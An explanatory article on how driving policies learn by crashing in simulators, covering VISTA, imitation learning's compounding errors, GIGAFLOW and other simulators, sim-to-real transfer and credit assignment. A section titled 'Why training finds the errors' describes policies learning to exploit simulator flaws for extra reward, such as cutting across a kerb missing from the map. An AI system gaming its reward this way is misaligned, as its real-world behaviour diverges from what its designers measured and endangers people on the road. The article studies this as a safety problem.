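# Learning to drive by crashing in simulation, and what it means for the safety of learned controllers

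## How a car learns to drive by crashing in a simulator

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts itself so that higher scores become more likely. Engineers have used it to train programs that play chess and Go, move robot arms and steer cars. For driving, this training usually takes place in a simulator, a program that computes what a virtual car would see and where it would go. The virtual car steers at random at first, so it crashes almost at once. It crashes less often over many more attempts, and eventually engineers load the trained program into a real car.

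Engineers choose the simulator and the score, and the program learns to drive by practicing, without anyone writing down the rules of driving. The engineers don't have to foresee every situation on the road, but nobody can look up what the finished program will do in a situation it never practiced, which raises a safety concern.

### One car on one road

A car is driving alone on a country road. Ten times a second, its computer receives an *observation*, here an image from a forward-facing camera, and responds with an *action*, here a steering angle. The function that turns observations into actions is the *policy*, usually written π. In practice it is a neural network, a long formula with many adjustable numbers, and training means adjusting those numbers.

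An observation captures only part of what is happening on the road. A camera picture does not show what is behind a parked truck or, on its own, how fast an oncoming car is moving. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) distinguishes an observation from the *state*, which is all the information that affects what happens next. Many policies are also deliberately random. For a given picture, π might hold the wheel steady with probability 0.7 and turn it slightly left or right with probability 0.15 each. Without some randomness during training, the car would always do the same thing in the same place and never try actions that might work better.

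After each action, the simulator advances a tenth of a second and gives the car a new observation and a *reward*, a number that scores the step. Engineers call this a *closed loop* because the car's steering determines what it sees next. An *episode* is one drive, from the start until the car crashes or leaves its lane.

Suppose the reward is one point per metre and the car moves at ten metres a second, so that it earns one point per step. The *return* is the sum of the rewards still to come in the episode, with later ones counting for less:

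G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the *discount*, a number between 0 and 1. If the car never crashes, the sum is 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 points for γ = 0.9 and 100 points for γ = 0.99. If the car will crash in five seconds, which is fifty steps, the return with γ = 0.9 is 9.95 out of 10, so avoiding the crash barely raises the return at that point. With γ = 0.99 the return is 39.5 out of 100, so avoiding the same crash more than doubles it. The discount therefore sets how far ahead a crash can influence the steering.

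The objective of training is to find the policy that makes the *expected* discounted return as large as possible:

maximise J(π) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

E stands for the average over all the drives the policy might produce, with their different starting points and chance events. This reward contains no penalty for crashing, so a crash lowers the return only because the car stops earning points. No one tells the car which steering angle would have been right, so the training algorithm has to work out from the returns which actions to make more likely. Most large driving experiments use proximal policy optimization (PPO) for this, which keeps each change to the policy small.

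### VISTA

In 2020, researchers at MIT, working with the Toyota Research Institute, let a policy trained this way steer a full-sized car. *Learning Robust Control Policies for End-to-End Autonomous Driving From Data-Driven Simulation* (Amini, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2020) describes the work, which used a simulator called VISTA (Virtual Image Synthesis and Transformation for Autonomy).

Before VISTA, artists and engineers had mostly built driving simulators by hand. VISTA started from video of a person driving down a few roads. A neural network estimated how far away everything in each frame was, and the simulator used those distances to turn the frame into a cloud of points in 3D space. When the virtual car left the person's path, the simulator moved the viewpoint through the cloud and produced the picture a camera would have taken from there. One recorded drive could therefore provide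 views along any number of other nearby paths.

MIT News' *System trains driverless cars in simulation before they hit the road* describes a driving policy that started with no information about lane markings or other vehicles and steered at random. It was scored on the distance it covered without crashing and got feedback only when it crashed. The simulator then moved the car to a new location for another attempt. Training took 10 to 15 hours. After the policy had driven 10,000 kilometres successfully in simulation, the researchers installed it in a real car.

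The car drove on roads that were new to the policy, which had been trained without human steering data. The researchers also started it from positions that mimicked near-crashes, such as half off the road or partly in another lane, and it steered back into its lane within several seconds. Amini told MIT News that other state-of-the-art controllers "all tragically failed" at this because they had not been trained on such data. The researchers believed this was the first time anyone had moved a policy of this kind from simulation to a full-scale car. But MIT News went beyond these results when it wrote that the vehicle learns to "safely navigate any situation it encounters". The tests covered new roads and bad starting positions, and the researchers still planned to simulate more complex interactions with other vehicles.

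Amini, Wang and colleagues (2021) released *VISTA 2.0*, an open-source version of VISTA that also simulates lidar (a laser sensor that measures distance) and event-based cameras. Policies trained in it also drove a full-scale car without modification, and were more robust than policies trained only on real-world data.

### Why copying human drivers falls short

The controllers that failed in Amini's comparison had learned from people. In *imitation learning*, engineers record what the camera saw and what a human driver did, then adjust the policy until its response to each picture matches the human's. Nobody has to crash, and data are plentiful. End-to-end driving models, which go straight from sensor data to driving commands, still mostly learn this way, according to *RoG-DAgger* (2026). The idea dates to Dean Pomerleau's driving network of 1988, and people have known about its main weakness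 since that year, according to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025).

Suppose a copying policy lets the car point half a degree too far to the right on a straight road. After twenty metres, the car is 17 centimetres from where the human would have been. The camera image now differs slightly from anything in the recordings, so the policy's next response is a little less reliable. If that response is also wrong, the car moves further out, into situations the recordings cover even less well. This is called *compounding error*. It is a case of *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations a policy trained on and those it meets in use. Here the policy's own driving causes the shift. A small average error on recorded frames is therefore necessary but not sufficient evidence that a policy can drive, as *Imitation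 Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) puts it.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, show how quickly mistakes can compound. Suppose a policy makes a mistake with probability ε at each step when it sees what the human saw, and the drive lasts T steps. If mistakes had no consequences, the expected number would be Tε. But one mistake can throw off all the steps after it. A mistake can happen at any of the T steps and affect at most T steps, so the expected number can reach T²ε. With a mistake rate of one in a thousand, a ten-second drive of 100 steps would have 0.1 expected mistakes without consequences and 10 in the worst case. Over twenty seconds, the figures are 0.2 and 40. This quadratic growth does occur in some problems, so it is not just an artefact of the proof.

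That count treats an action as either right or wrong, but a steering angle can take any value in a range, and the theoretical results for such actions are worse. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that for some control problems the error of a smooth, non-random policy that learns only from recordings grows exponentially with the length of the task. This happens even in systems where small disturbances would die out on their own. They also found that a policy may avoid this problem by committing to several actions at a time, and that plain copying works if the expert's recordings cover a wide enough range of states. Such recordings are hard to get in driving, because good drivers spend nearly all their time in the middle of the lane.

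Measurements on current models fit this picture. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading driving models on ordinary turns at junctions. Four of them had scores on NAVSIM, a popular benchmark that scores a four-second plan from a recorded frame, and their plans succeeded on 86 to 95% of turns. When all six had to drive by themselves in photorealistic simulators, they passed 36% of the turns on average, even though the pass rule was more lenient. The recorded human drives passed 88 to 100%. Inside junctions, one model's plans strayed more than a metre from the human path on 2 to 3% of frames when the car was where the human had been, and on 12% when the model drove on from positions it had reached by itself. Turning the car by four degrees at the entry to a junction made models fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they had otherwise passed, but only when the car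 was turned to one particular side, which differed from model to model. *RoG-DAgger* describes a related mismatch with traffic, in which a model named SimLingo came much closer to collisions when it drove by itself than the drivers in its training data ever had.

The recordings therefore don't show how to get back on course. One remedy is to push the car off its line and record its return. Another is DAgger (dataset aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced. The policy drives, an expert gives the right action for each state the policy reached, and the engineers add those examples to the data and retrain. They then repeat the cycle. If a good driver can undo the policy's mistakes within a few steps, errors with DAgger grow roughly in proportion to T rather than T squared.

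Gao and colleagues tried both on an open-source lane-keeping model that passed 19% of turns in one simulator. Training on recorded drives raised the pass rate to 51%, and DAgger in the simulator then raised it to 76%. Staged recoveries helped less. After training on them, the model survived 23 of 27 deliberate pushes, while a version trained equally long without them survived 14. However, the model trained on recoveries did no better on the turns it drove by itself. It is plausible that the states worth practising are the ones the policy's own errors lead to, and that engineers have trouble guessing them in advance.

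Practice that allows crashes puts the car in those states and needs no expert. A car that steers at random soon ends up on the verge or in the wrong lane, at all sorts of bad angles. Most of these excursions end in a crash, and training takes an enormous number of crashes. Now and then a lucky turn of the wheel brings the car back and it keeps earning points, so the training makes that turn more likely. The car always practises in the states its current policy reaches, so the practice changes as the policy improves. The MIT car learned its recoveries this way, without any human demonstrating them.

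### Why the crashes are simulated

In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) ran the same loop on a real car, a two-seat electric Renault Twizy, on 250 metres of private road. The policy received the camera picture, the speed and the steering angle, and it chose a steering angle and a target speed. The reward was forward speed. A safety driver took over when the car left the lane and could no longer recover, which ended the episode, so the return was in effect the distance covered without human help. The driver then put the car back in the middle of the lane while the computer adjusted the policy, and the next episode began.

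The best version, which first compressed each picture into a short description, learned in 11 episodes, after driving 195.5 metres in 15 minutes. It then followed the whole road without the safety driver intervening. A version that worked from the raw picture needed 35 episodes, and the safety driver still had to intervene once. On the same road, a car that drove straight ahead needed 11 interventions, and one that steered at random needed 34.

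Lane-following on one short, quiet road is a modest task, and the conditions that made the experiment safe also keep it from scaling. Any speed above 10 km/h ended the episode. When another driver wanted to use the road, the researchers stopped the episode and discarded it. They also had to weigh the random steering that the car needed for learning against the comfort of the person on board. Most importantly, the safety driver stepped in before anything went badly wrong, so the car never crashed or got to try escaping a crash. Kendall and colleagues also pointed to a problem that taking more risks would not solve. As the policy improves, interventions become rare, so it gets less of the signal it learns from.

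Crashes are rare on real roads. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) cites one police-reported crash per 800,000 kilometres for the United States, and one per 24,800 kilometres for the harder streets of San Francisco. A car that already drove as well as the average American would have to cover 800 million kilometres to learn from a thousand crashes. At the San Francisco rate, it would still need about 25 million. Reinforcement learning needs far more experience than anyone can safely collect on real roads, according to *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026). After a crash in a simulator, the simulation just restarts.

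Training runs have grown since these two experiments. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) reached 1.6 billion simulated kilometres in a single run by letting one policy control all the road users at once. Waymo (2026) says it has driven billions of virtual miles, in addition to the nearly 200 million miles its cars have driven on real roads with no human at the wheel.

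Driving farther in simulation does not by itself expose a car to more kinds of situation. VISTA could put a car half off the road as often as the researchers liked, and the car became good at getting back, but VISTA could not yet make another driver pull out in front. Any policy that learns by crashing has practised only the crashes that its simulator can produce. That leaves open which situations the practice omits and what the policy does when it meets them.

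## What the simulator leaves out

At every step, a driving simulator computes where each car goes next and what the policy then observes. A policy that learns by crashing may need billions of steps, so engineers have to leave things out to save computing time. Some drop the camera and give the policy a list of nearby objects. Others have the simulator draw images, crude or realistic, and a few companies now use neural networks that generate the images as video. Each choice changes what the policy can practise, and policies also tend to learn to exploit the simulator's errors during training.

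### Cars as rectangles

GIGAFLOW, the simulator in which Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple simulated their 1.6 billion kilometres of driving, does not render images. It represents roads as chains of four-sided tiles, each a metre long, and road users as rectangles. The policy receives numbers for its own speed and steering angle, its distance from the middle of the lane, the shape of the road nearby, and the position, size, heading and speed of up to 20 other road users within 200 metres. PufferDrive, an open-source program for the same kind of training, and Waymax, which starts its scenes from traffic that Waymo's cars recorded, also work with objects instead of images.

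A training step in GIGAFLOW covers 0.3 seconds. It starts when the policy picks one of 12 actions. Each action sets the *jerk*, which is how fast the acceleration changes. There are four settings along the road (−15, −4, 0 and 4 m/s³) and three sideways (−4, 0 and 4). Take a car 4.5 metres long that is driving straight ahead at 10 m/s. The policy picks a sideways jerk of 4 and leaves the speed alone. After 0.3 seconds the sideways acceleration is

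a = 0 + 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 m/s²

A car at speed v on a curve of radius r has a sideways acceleration of v²/r, so this car must be on a curve with a radius of 100/1.2, or about 83 metres. GIGAFLOW gets the steering angle from a *bicycle model*, which merges the two front wheels into one, does the same with the rear wheels, and assumes that the tyres never slide. If L is the distance between the axles, which GIGAFLOW sets at 60% of the car's length, then

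tan δ = L/r = 2.7/83

and the steering angle δ is just under 2 degrees. The front wheels can turn by about 10 degrees in one step, so the car reaches this angle easily. It then moves 3 metres along the curve, which turns it by 2 degrees and puts it 5 centimetres to one side.

The strongest braking setting takes a car from no braking to 4.5 m/s² in a single step. GIGAFLOW caps braking at 5 m/s² and sideways acceleration at 4 m/s², regardless of the policy's output.

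GIGAFLOW checks whether a car is off the road by testing five points, the centre of the car's rectangle and its four corners, each of which must lie on a tile. This test alone could miss a car that straddles a traffic island with all four corners on the road. GIGAFLOW therefore also keeps a set of points just outside the road's edges, and a car that covers any of them counts as off the road.

Checking only whether two cars' rectangles overlap at the end of a step would miss some collisions. Two cars heading toward each other, each travelling at 20 m/s, close a gap of 12 metres in 0.3 seconds, so they could pass through each other between steps. GIGAFLOW instead traces the path of each corner of one car relative to the other, and registers a collision if a path crosses the other car's rectangle.

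GIGAFLOW records a collision but doesn't simulate what happens physically afterward. Cars don't spin, crumple or get pushed into the next lane, and only a penalty that grows with speed reflects how severe the crash was. A policy trained this way gets plenty of practice in the seconds before first contact but none in what follows. It therefore can't learn in GIGAFLOW what human drivers sometimes have to do after a first impact, such as keeping a struck car out of oncoming traffic.

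In return, the engineers gained speed. Eight graphics processors (GPUs) in one machine run 38,400 copies of the world at once, each with up to 150 road users. Every hour they produce 4.4 billion *transitions*, each of which is one road user moving by one step. That comes to 7.2 million kilometres of travel an hour, about 360,000 times faster than real time. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues put the cost at under $5 per million kilometres, so a full run, which takes under ten days, costs less than $8,000.

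### Drawing what a camera would see

GIGAFLOW gives each simulated driver a list of the nearest road users. A real car has to work out what is around it from cameras and other sensors, and some road users will be out of sight. GIGAFLOW does not explicitly model one vehicle hiding another.

CARLA, an open-source simulator from 2017, draws a city from hand-made 3D models. Researchers use it widely for testing, but it is slow for training on billions of steps. *3D Gaussian splatting* starts from recordings of real streets. A program fits a very large number of small, soft-edged coloured blobs to the scene until they reproduce the recordings, and can then draw it from other positions. The results look like photographs as long as the virtual car stays near the real car's path. VISTA, the MIT simulator, also relied on recorded drives. According to Waymo, simulators that only reconstruct recordings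 break down visually when the simulated route differs too much from the original, because no camera recorded what belongs there.

In 2026, two groups tried simpler images that take less computation to draw. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) argue that a policy needs the right geometry more than realistic images. Their simulator, Gigapixel, draws vehicles and people as boxes, lane markings as thin strips and traffic lights as small spheres. It runs 50,000 steps a second on one GPU, counting each road user's steps separately. At 512 by 512 pixels, it draws about 1,000 times faster than HUGSIM, a simulator based on Gaussian splatting.

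Even with faster rendering, reinforcement learning from images took a lot of compute because running and updating the large image networks became the main computational load. Rowe and colleagues therefore trained a small policy on object lists for 25 billion steps, then used it as the expert in DAgger to correct larger policies that drove from images. The image-based policies needed only 150 million steps. In a comparison on a smaller network, DAgger reached a given driving score in about one three-thousandth of the steps that reinforcement learning took.

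The expert can see cars that are hidden from the camera policy, though. When the expert brakes for a car behind a wall, the camera policy has to copy an action that nothing in its own images explains. Yin, Ramzi and colleagues (2026) removed the expert in *Pictura*. Their program draws simple shapes on the same part of the GPU that runs the network, and produces up to 2 million images a second on one GPU. Their policy, Alberti, learned using only PPO from four low-resolution cameras, each 96 by 54 pixels, over 50 billion steps and about 35 million kilometres. Training ran at about 1.3 million steps a second, close to GIGAFLOW's rate, but used 32 newer-generation GPUs compared with GIGAFLOW's eight.

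On the maps it trained on, Alberti drove somewhat worse than a policy that received object lists, even with the items a camera cannot measure removed from those lists. In medium traffic, its at-fault collision rate was 0.060 against 0.037, and its red-light violation rate was 0.058 against 0.009. The researchers suggest it ran more red lights because a distant traffic light covers too few pixels. On road layouts from Waymo's recordings, which neither policy had trained on, Alberti reached 86% of its goals, against 59% for the object-list policy and 72% for a third policy with the full lists. Yin and colleagues attribute Alberti's advantage to the drawings, which look much the same for invented and real roads, while raw numbers such as lane spacing differ.

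The researchers also measured how much the object-list policy relied on things no driver could see. In 88,000 tests, they deleted one nearby road user from a scene and compared the policy's probability of braking before and after. For Alberti, the effect shrank as the road user became more hidden, and it was zero for one fully out of sight. The object-list policy still reacted to road users it could not have seen. At blind corners with a car coming the other way, Alberti approached more slowly. At similar corners with nobody coming, Alberti was just as careful, but the object-list policy sped up.

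Leaving something out of a simulator can make simulated driving easier than real driving, as well as simpler. A policy of the second kind can therefore have an excellent record in its own simulator for a reason that doesn't apply on the road.

### Generated worlds

Rowe and colleagues list debris, unusual obstacles, weather and lighting among the things Gigapixel cannot represent. Its boxes cannot show a flooded street or a mattress sliding off a roof. A *generative world model* is a neural network, trained on large amounts of video, that produces the next camera frames from the previous ones and what the car has just done.

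NVIDIA describes a video generator called OmniDreams, which it built by training a general video model further on 21,000 hours of driving. The driving policy looks at the current frames and chooses an action. A separate program, AlpaSim, then works out where the car and everyone else are. OmniDreams generates a few new frames from that layout, a text description of the scene and its own recent frames, and the policy chooses again. OmniDreams generates only a few frames at a time because the policy might do something different at any moment.

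Waymo announced its own version, the Waymo World Model, in February 2026. It is based on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind, and generates lidar readings as well as camera images. Engineers can change the weather with a text prompt, move other road users, or send the car down a different route from the recorded one. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a truck facing the wrong way across the road.

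This realism takes a lot of computation. OmniDreams generates four camera views at 105 frames a second on 16 GPUs. For one car with cameras running at 30 frames a second, that is about 3.5 times faster than real time. GIGAFLOW runs roughly 100,000 times faster than that on eight GPUs. At present, generated worlds are better suited to testing a policy or practising particular situations than to a billion kilometres of trial and error.

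Generated scenes are also harder to check for accuracy. An engineer can read a bicycle model and find where it is wrong. A network trained on few examples of cars meeting elephants has little basis for predicting how the elephant will move, but its prediction will look convincing whether or not it is right. Waymo's announcement shows many examples but gives no measurements of accuracy.

NVIDIA checked OmniDreams against NuRec, a simulator that reconstructs recorded drives. It ran four driving systems through the same 501 scenes in both simulators, and both ranked the systems in the same order. NVIDIA concludes that developers would reach the same conclusions in either. This evidence is useful but limited. Three of the four systems were the same model with four cameras, two cameras and one, so most of the order was easy to predict. NuRec is also a simulator, and NVIDIA itself trusts it only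 near the recorded path. The main advantage NVIDIA claims for OmniDreams is realism far from that path, where NuRec is not a reliable comparison.

### Bugs and impossible corners

Simulators also contain mistakes, and these matter more as the policy improves. Suppose a bug produces one false crash per million kilometres. While the policy still crashes every 100 kilometres, the bug accounts for about one crash in 10,000, and nobody notices. Once the policy has a real crash only every 3 million kilometres, the bug causes three out of four crashes in the log.

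Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that as policies trained in GIGAFLOW got better, extremely rare bugs came to dominate the remaining collisions and off-road events. Many of the off-road events happened at gaps between neighbouring lanes, some less than a millimetre wide, caused by small numerical errors in the map files. The team changed the rule so that any point within 15 centimetres of a tile counted as on the road. They trained policies, watched videos of the crashes, fixed the bugs they found and trained again, and each round turned up more bugs. To check quickly whether a change to the program had broken something, they also built a simplified version with one car, which could train a policy in under 20 minutes. In CARLA, a bug could leave a pedestrian who had collided with someone else in a faulty state, causing collisions that counted against the car under test.

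Watching videos of crashes helps find crashes that should not have happened, but it misses crashes that the simulator failed to register and manoeuvres that should have ended in a crash, because neither is included in the videos.

Researchers at the University of Tartu in Estonia found an error of this more awkward type. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* describes how they trained policies in PufferDrive on a map of their own city, where they hope to use them. In early experiments the cars took sharp bends at speeds that would be impossible in the real world. PufferDrive did not limit the tyres' grip, so the cars did not need to slow down.

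The simulator now gives each car a friction coefficient μ between 0.7 and 1.3 and limits its total acceleration to μg, where g is 9.81 m/s². On a bend with a radius of 20 metres, a car at 50 km/h needs a sideways acceleration of 9.6 m/s². With μ = 0.7 the tyres can supply only 6.9 m/s², so the car follows a wider curve with a radius of 28 metres. In most streets that puts it in the wrong lane or on the pavement, so the policy learns to brake before the bend.

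The second change was to vary how cars respond to commands. PufferDrive originally carried out the policy's steering and acceleration commands exactly. CARLA's cars don't, and policies trained on exact commands made no meaningful progress there because they steered too much or too little. The researchers then gave each car a steering gain and an acceleration gain, both between 0.9 and 1.1, and multiplied every command by the matching gain. A command for 10 degrees of steering might produce 9 or 11. The policy isn't told the gains, so it has to watch where the car goes and correct. With this variation, the policies could drive in CARLA. GIGAFLOW also varies its cars' responses, but its policy is given the values.

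Some differences between the simulators were in their rules. The Tartu version of PufferDrive counts a red-light violation when a car touches the stop line while the light is red. CARLA also penalises a car that has crossed the line but has not fully entered the junction when the light changes. The policy had learned PufferDrive's definition, which became apparent only when it was tested in CARLA. The researchers examined 110 red-light violations there and attributed about 84% of them to this difference in rules.

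### Why training finds the errors

A small error in a simulator can do disproportionate harm if it gives the policy extra reward, because training makes whatever earned more reward more likely. The same error would do only a little harm if the policy moved through the simulator at random.

Write the return that a policy π gets in the simulator as the return it would get on the road plus an error:

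V_sim(π) = V_road(π) + e(π)

Training looks for the policy with the highest V_sim. Suppose a careful policy would earn 90 points both on the road and in the simulator. Another policy cuts across a kerb that is missing from the simulator's map, so it earns 100 points in the simulator but would earn only 40 on the road. Training selects the second policy. That policy crosses the kerb on every drive, whereas one that steered at random might cross it once in 10,000 drives, so the error would hardly affect its average score.

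If the simulator makes a harmless manoeuvre look dangerous, the policy avoids it and loses a little time. The errors that persist through training are therefore mostly those that make a manoeuvre look safer than it is.

Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, work this out for simulators that learn from data. Engineers usually train such a simulator to make its average prediction error small. Dann and colleagues point out that a simulator can have 99% predictive accuracy and still be wrong about one crucial transition, which a policy can learn to visit repeatedly. They propose a different target:

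minimise over simulators M̂ the largest value, over policies π, of |V_π(M) − V_π(M̂)|

Here M is the real world, and V_π is the return that policy π collects in the real world or the simulator. The expression describes a game in which one player looks for the policy whose simulated return is furthest from its real return, and the other changes the simulator to close that gap.

They also give a limit on how large the gap can get:

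gap ≤ R/(1 − γ)² × d

R is the largest reward in a single step, γ is the discount, and d is the simulator's worst error in predicting a single step, measured as the largest difference between the simulated and real probabilities of any outcome. If the reward is at most one point per step and γ = 0.99, a perfect drive is worth 100 points. The gap can then be as large as 10 points if d is 0.001, and 100 points, the entire possible score, if d is 0.01. GIGAFLOW trains with γ = 0.999, at which a d of 0.001 is enough to make the limit useless. Most policies will have gaps far smaller than these worst cases, but training searches for unusual policies, so we can't assume that the typical case will apply.

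Dann and colleagues find the simulator's worst errors by training a second policy whose reward is the simulator's prediction error. This policy goes where the simulator is most wrong and collects real data there, and the simulator learns from that data. On five control tasks, such as swinging a pendulum, this cut the prediction error in the most sensitive regions by a factor of 1.55 to 2.2 compared with ordinary training. For the pendulum, the error in the sensitive regions fell from 0.178 to 0.081, while the average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076, a trade the researchers intended. They then trained policies for four tasks entirely inside simulators built this way, and the policies came close to the best possible return when tested outside the simulator. Policies from a conventionally built simulator failed at three of the four tasks.

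None of these tasks involved driving, and the "real world" in them was another simulator. The method would also be awkward to use on a car. It requires collecting real data in the situations where a policy would exploit the simulator, which for driving include the moments just before a crash.

### From the simulator to a real car

The *sim-to-real gap* is the difference between simulator and road that makes a policy perform worse on the road. *Sim2Real-AD* (Huang, Wan et al., 2026) divides it into two parts. The *observation gap* is the difference between what the policy observed in training and what a real car's sensors provide. The *dynamics gap* is the difference between how the simulated car and the real car respond to the same command. The two gaps make each other worse, because a policy that receives unfamiliar observations gives unreliable commands, which the car then carries out in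 an unfamiliar way.

A common remedy is *domain randomization*, in which engineers vary the simulator's properties at random during training so that the policy cannot depend on any one setting. If the real car's properties fall within the range, the real car is one more variation. The hidden steering gains in the Tartu study are an example. GIGAFLOW stretches and mirrors its eight maps into 128 versions, varies the timing of traffic lights, and switches all the lights off in a fifth of its episodes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that the varied lights helped on recorded city data, where the light states are often wrong.

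Randomization covers only the factors that designers thought to vary, over the ranges they chose. The Tartu policies were trained with friction between 0.7 and 1.3, which is about right for a dry road. Friction on ice can be near 0.1, far outside that range, and GIGAFLOW's simulated cars never slide.

*Simulation-Based Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Autonomous Driving* (Osiński, Jakubowski and colleagues, 2019) describes an early transfer of a driving policy from simulation to a full-size car. The policy received the image from a single camera and a *segmentation* of that image, in which every pixel carries a label such as "road" or "vehicle". Labelled real images were used only to train the segmentation network. Segmentation helps with the observation gap because a simulated road and a real one look different but get the same label.

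Huang and colleagues took this further with a policy trained in CARLA and a full-size electric Ford van. In CARLA, the policy learned from a perfect overhead map of its surroundings, but the van has one forward-facing camera. An existing segmentation network labels each pixel of the camera image, and a geometric calculation that assumes flat ground projects the labels onto an overhead map. This map has the same format as CARLA's, with 192 by 192 cells and 14 layers for things like road surface, vehicles and pedestrians.

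To address the dynamics gap, the policy outputs a target curve and speed instead of a steering angle, and a small program converts these into commands for the particular vehicle. To follow a curve with a radius of 20 metres, a car with 2.7 metres between its axles has to turn its front wheels by 7.7 degrees, while a van with 3.7 metres between its axles needs 10.5 degrees. At the car's steering angle, the van would run wide, following a curve with a radius of 27 metres. Moving the policy to another vehicle takes about 30 minutes of calibration, mostly for the camera and the speed control.

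Changing the observations and the commands at the same time made training unstable, so Huang and colleagues made the changes in two stages. The policy first trained for a million steps with the new commands and CARLA's perfect maps. It then trained for another 500,000 steps on maps made from CARLA's simulated camera pictures, which had the same gaps and distortions that the van's maps would have. On the van, processing from camera to command took about 27 milliseconds, within the limit of 50. The van followed other cars, avoided obstacles and handled stop signs in Madison, Wisconsin, without the policy having trained on any real driving.

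Huang and colleagues call this a proof of concept, and the set-up was limited. The van followed a route recorded by GPS on an earlier drive. Its map from above covers 20 by 20 metres, centred on the van, so it shows only 10 metres ahead. A vehicle that brakes at 5 m/s² stops in about 7 metres from 30 km/h but needs 19 from 50 km/h, so at the higher speed it could not stop for an obstacle that had only just appeared on the map. Their mathematical guarantee limits the loss of performance on the road by an amount that depends on three errors: in the map, in following commands, and in the remaining difference between simulated and real observations. The last of these is multiplied by the same factor of 1/(1 − γ)² as in the limit from Dann and colleagues, so a small difference in observations can still allow a large loss.

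To address the observation gap, Rowe and colleagues paired real camera images with Gigapixel drawings of the same scenes. They froze the part of the network that plans the route and adjusted only the part that processes images, until a photograph and its drawing produced nearly the same internal signals. On HUGSIM, which reconstructs real streets, their best policy scored 38.5, compared with 35.7 for the same network trained to imitate human drivers. For a simpler version of the policy, leaving out the step that matches internal signals cut the score from 33.2 to 18.5, so much of the skill from the box world was lost. The imitating network did better in the hardest scenes, where other drivers are most aggressive, scoring 32.5 against 21.6. Rowe and colleagues attribute this to its habit of driving fast, which let it get away from those drivers. All of these scores come from a simulator, and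 Yin and colleagues have not yet tried Alberti on real camera images.

GIGAFLOW's policy has not driven a real car either. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say they worked entirely in simulation and largely left out perception, and that a working system would need to model sensors much more closely. They write that nobody can make claims about how well such policies would drive in the physical world until someone applies transfer methods like these.

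## How a crash changes the policy

When a simulated car crashes, the learning algorithm receives one negative reward at the end of a long series of steps. The mistake that led to the crash may have come several seconds earlier, but the rewards don't show when it happened. Researchers call this the *credit assignment problem*. In driving, they usually train a second network to estimate how well the drive is going at each step, then use those estimates to judge how much each earlier step contributed to the crash.

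PPO does this in rounds. The current policy drives a large number of simulated cars for a fixed number of steps (128 in GIGAFLOW, or about 38 seconds). For every step, the algorithm works out whether the action turned out better or worse than expected. It makes the better actions more likely and the worse ones less likely, discards the recorded driving, and starts the next round with the changed policy.

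### Estimating what a situation is worth

The second network is the *value function*, or *critic*. For each situation s, it outputs one number, V(s), an estimate of the total future reward the current policy will collect from there. A car on a clear road has a high value, and a car about to hit a wall has a value close to the penalty for crashing. In GIGAFLOW, the policy and the critic are separate networks with three million adjustable numbers each. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that keeping them separate produced more robust policies.

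The *temporal-difference error* compares the critic's estimates before and after a single step:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

The error is the reward for the step, plus the discounted value of the car's current situation, minus the value of its previous one. The error is zero if the step went exactly as well as the critic had estimated.

Suppose a car pulls out at a junction in front of an oncoming car. The critic's estimate is 0.5 just before the car pulls out, 0.3 one step later and −0.2 a step after that. Then the cars collide. The crash pays −1 and ends the episode, the other steps pay nothing, and the discount γ is 1 to keep the sums simple. The errors are:

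- Step 1, pulling out: δ₁ = 0 + 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2
- Step 2, carrying on: δ₂ = 0 + (−0.2) − 0.3 = −0.5
- Step 3, the crash: δ₃ = −1 + 0 − (−0.2) = −0.8

The 0 after the −1 in the last line is the value of whatever follows the crash, which is 0 because the episode is over and the car can receive no more reward. If an episode stops only because time has run out, using 0 would give a car cruising safely at a value of 0.5 an error of −0.5 for doing nothing wrong. GIGAFLOW stops episodes after 360 seconds, and it then adds the critic's estimate for the final situation to the last reward. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar rule for a driving simulator built at the company Applied Intuition.

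### How blame reaches the early mistake

Taken one at a time, these errors put most of the blame on the third step, when the crash was probably unavoidable. What the algorithm needs is the *advantage* of each action, which is how much better or worse it turned out than the critic expected. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, estimate it by adding up an action's own error and all the later ones, with later errors counting for less:

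Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The number λ (lambda) lies between 0 and 1 and sets how quickly the later errors fade. With λ = 0.9, the advantages are easiest to work out backward from the crash:

- A₃ = −0.8
- A₂ = −0.5 + 0.9 × (−0.8) = −1.22
- A₁ = −0.2 + 0.9 × (−1.22) ≈ −1.30

Pulling out had the smallest error of the three steps, but it now has the most negative advantage. The car's prospects were better at that point than at the other two steps, so the crash was a bigger drop from what was expected.

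With λ = 0, the advantage of pulling out would be only −0.2, and the update would depend entirely on how far the critic's estimate fell in that one step. If the critic is wrong, this biases the updates, and Schulman and colleagues point out that bias can lead to a poor policy even with unlimited data. With λ = 1, the advantage would be −1.5, the whole drop from 0.5 to −1, whatever the critic estimated in between. But each action would then also get full credit or blame for whatever other drivers did afterward, which makes the advantage estimates noisy.

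GIGAFLOW uses λ = 0.95 and γ = 0.999, so the weight of an error halves about every 13 steps, or 4 seconds. An action 30 seconds before a crash directly receives about half a percent of the final error.

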